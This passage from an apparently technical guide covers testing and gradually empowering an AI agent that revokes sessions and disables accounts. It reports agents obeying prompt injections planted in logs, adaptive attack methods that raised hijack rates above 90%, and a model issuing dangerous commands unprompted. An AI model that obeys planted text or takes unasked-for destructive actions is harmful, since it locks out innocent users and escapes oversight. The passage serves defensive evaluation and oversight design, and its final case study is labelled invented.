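At one call a second, with five minutes to detect the theft and 15 to revoke access, a thief could change 1,200 accounts.

### What zero hijacks in 160 runs shows

Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 test runs with debugging agents. If each run has the same chance p of a hijack, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

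u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 160 runs, u is 2.3%, which is also the figure Shah reports. If the true rate were that high, 100 hostile log entries would have about a 90% chance of causing at least one hijack:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

This is a pessimistic reading, and the true rate could be zero. But password spraying can put 100 entries in a log within minutes, so the company can't treat the result as proof of safety.

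The interval is also too narrow, because the 160 runs used only 32 texts, five times each. Repeats of one text tend to agree. For example, GPT-4o obeyed one text in all five runs and another in none. Counting only 32 independent cases raises the upper end to about 11%, and at that rate 20 hostile entries would give a 90% chance of a hijack. The most reasonable bound lies between the original upper end and 11%, since repeats add some information but less than new texts do.

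To bring the bound below 1%, a company would need to test about 370 different texts without a hijack, or about 3,700 to bring it below 0.1%. Even then, the bound holds only if future attacks resemble the test texts, and attackers have good reason to write different ones.

The hijack rate also excludes harmful actions that an agent takes without a planted instruction, such as the dangerous commands Sonnet 4.6 issued on its own. Testers should therefore count every change that the case didn't justify.

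### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is. CAISI, the NIST centre that tested ChatGPT Agent, measured this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, the strongest existing attack on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company.

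CAISI also looked at five harmful actions separately. The average success rate was 57%, but success rates and potential damage varied widely between actions. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. The distribution company should likewise report hijacks separately for each action, because an average that mixes session revocations with credential resets could hide the result that matters most.

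*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later found the same gap. It tested 12 defences with methods that try an attack, score it and use the result to write a better one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

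These attacks can succeed with few attempts and little feedback. Ma and colleagues gave a language model six rounds to improve each planted text, and told it only whether the agent had carried out the planted action. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the hijack rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. The rate reached 54.2% when the user let outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page, determine the action entirely. The account-response agent is partly exposed to this, because its decision to disable an account depends on what the logs contain. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the hijack rate at or below 11% for every type of task, which supports putting limits in the broker.

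The result also depends on how strong the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents share notes while they searched for a prompt injection that worked. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each. When the attackers also ran on Argon, the target resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when the attackers had their full budget of 320 tries. The actions the attackers tried to trigger were harmless, and the researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so a complete product might do better.

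A failed attack can also mislead testers. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports that an automated attacker failed against most of the models and defences tested. The paper does not treat this as evidence of safety, because the attacker had no successes to learn from.

The company should therefore use a fixed set of texts to compare versions of its agent, and an adaptive attack to look for failures. Attacks that have beaten strong models are a good starting point. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Even Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, carried out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

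Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger if the attacker sees more than a real intruder would. Nasr and colleagues used the confidence scores of the filters they were trying to evade in their search, but an outsider would rarely have those scores. The company's testers should see only what an intruder would see, such as whether the agent has ended the intruder's session.

### Authority in stages

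Under staged authority, the agent gets more power only after it meets a stated condition at its current level. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, recommends starting with past incidents, then live alerts with read-only access, then supervised actions, and finally a limited set of actions without supervision. The first action should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically.

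For the account-response agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the directory permits | Condition for entering | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading; analysts don't see the agent's verdicts | It runs on past alerts in the copy without breaking its limits | Any attempt to exceed its read access |
| Recommend | Reading; analysts make the changes by hand | It finds at least 90% of staged intrusions | It falls below 90% in a monthly test |
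| Reversible actions | Revoking sessions and disabling ordinary accounts, for named alert types | It meets set limits on all five measures | Two wrong lockouts in a month, or any change outside the alert |
| Wider powers | Credential resets and temporary administrator rights, always with approval | Six months at the previous stage and a successful recovery drill | Any use without valid approval |

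The company has to enforce each stage through permissions, because a model may act even when instructed not to. In the first two stages, neither the agent nor the broker should have permission to change accounts.

Each kind of action needs its own track record. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework for giving agents more autonomy, in which an agent can have different levels of autonomy for different skills. Promotion requires both evidence and a person's recorded decision, so an agent can never promote itself. Demotion is automatic when quality falls, which suits an agent that works at night, when there may be nobody checking its results.

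The observing stage provides evidence that later stages can't, because analysts reach their own verdicts without knowing the agent's. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) defines a similar "shadow" mode, in which the system records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. Once analysts see the agent's recommendations, they may agree out of habit, so a high approval rate no longer shows that the agent is right.

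*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out another flaw in approval rates. If a person corrects every proposal before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would still make those mistakes if it acted alone. The company should count unchanged approvals and keep a record of rejected proposals. If unchanged approvals and reversed actions both rise, the analysts are probably paying less attention.

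One argument for expanding an agent's authority in stages is that new employees also get more responsibility as they show good judgement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison but also calls for independent evidence, such as hidden tests and simulated attacks. This evidence matters because six months without an attack show how the agent handles ordinary alerts, but not how it would handle an attacker who has studied it. Some attackers may also wait until the agent has powers worth exploiting.

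*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) would allow unsupervised security actions only if they are reversible, their consequences are limited, and a person can stop them as they happen. An analyst who is asleep at 02:10 can't stop them, so the company needs an alarm that wakes her after several lockouts, and the hourly cap has to limit the damage until she responds.

Some agents should never reach the last stage. The NCSC advises companies to first assess how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If most attacks on the company came during office hours, an agent that only recommended actions might be enough.

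### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a change to its settings or instructions | Hijack, wrong targets and missed attacks |
| New tool, tool version, data source or log format | The same three, with text planted in every new field |
| New permission, role or group membership | Graph of reachable authority, and harm before detection |
| New approval rule or on-call arrangement | Night-time approvals and the shutdown drill |
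| Stronger attacking model or newly published technique | Adaptive attack |

A new model version needs a full test even if its provider describes it as safer. When Argon had 150 tries at each of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31%. A company that had to go back to the older version would lose that improvement. CAISI's tests also show that a version can improve against known attacks without being safe. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but not the ones testers wrote for it.

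Changes to the agent's instructions can matter as much. Six of Shah's texts tried to make the agent run an attacker's program. When the instructions changed from allowing fixes to ordering them, GPT-4o went from obeying these texts in 22 of 30 runs to 28, while Llama 3.3 went from 29 to 19. Six texts are too few to explain the difference, but an engineer who rewrites a sentence of the instructions can't assume that the old results still hold.

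The company should ask its provider for a fixed model version and run any replacement in the observing stage before switching. If the provider changes the model without warning, the agent should lose its power to act until it passes that stage again. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* also treats promotion as reversible, returning an agent to read-only work after a material change. The company will respond more slowly to real attacks while the agent cannot act, so it should keep a scripted playbook that can revoke sessions in the clearest cases.

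The last row of the table applies even when nothing inside the company has changed. Argon's perfect score against the weaker attackers would have been out of date as soon as intruders could use a model as strong as Argon. Retesting on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, helps because nobody will announce when intruders gain access to such a model.

### Deciding whether the agent may disable accounts

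Suppose the distribution company is giving its agent powers in stages. The agent has made recommendations for three months, and the company must now decide whether to let it disable ordinary accounts without approval. Before testing, the company wrote down a condition for each measure. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack, fixed texts | None in 400 different texts | None |
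| Hijack, adaptive attack | No change outside the alert and no administrator affected | 3 lockouts in 40 scenarios, all of ordinary accounts in the alert |
| Wrong targets | At most two wrong lockouts a month, even at the upper end of the 95% interval | Depends on the alert type |
| Missed attacks | At least 54 of 60 staged intrusions found | 56 |
| Harm before detection | An alarm wakes the analyst before a script has disabled 20 accounts | After 10 |
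| Time to revoke | At most 15 minutes | 47 minutes |

Tests with the fixed texts put the upper bound on the hijack rate at 0.9%, but the adaptive attack still got three innocent employees locked out. The company accepts this result because the broker kept the damage small and analysts can reverse it. It would not accept the same result for credential resets.

The shutdown drill failed. The testers had copied an ordinary access token from the broker, and the directory kept accepting it for 47 minutes after the analyst disabled the service principal. The developers changed the broker to request tokens that support early revocation, and in a second drill the directory refused the copied token after six minutes.

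The agent had recommended 117 lockouts in the three months, and 60 of them were wrong. On that total alone, the company would refuse. The two alert types give very different results:

| Alert type | Recommended lockouts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Password spraying | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Sign-in from an unfamiliar place | 77 | 59 (77%) |

For password spraying, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%. At roughly 13 lockouts a month, that would mean 1.8 wrong lockouts, just within the limit. The gap exists because the evidence is clear after password spraying but weak when an employee may simply be travelling.

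The company lets the agent disable ordinary accounts after password spraying, up to the hourly cap. For sign-ins from unfamiliar places, the agent may only revoke sessions, because an employee affected by a mistake has to do little more than sign in again. The broker's service principal has the rights for these two actions but not the right to reset credentials, so a thief who stole its credential could lock employees out but not sign in as them.

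The agent goes back to only recommending lockouts if it wrongly disables two accounts in a month. If its true error rate is the 2.5% seen so far, this rule will demote it needlessly in about 4% of months. If the true rate is 13%, the rule will catch it in only about half of months. Demoting the agent after one wrong lockout would catch a bad agent sooner, but would also demote a good one in more than a quarter of months. The company sets the limit at two and has an analyst review every lockout the next morning, since the rule only works if someone finds the mistakes.
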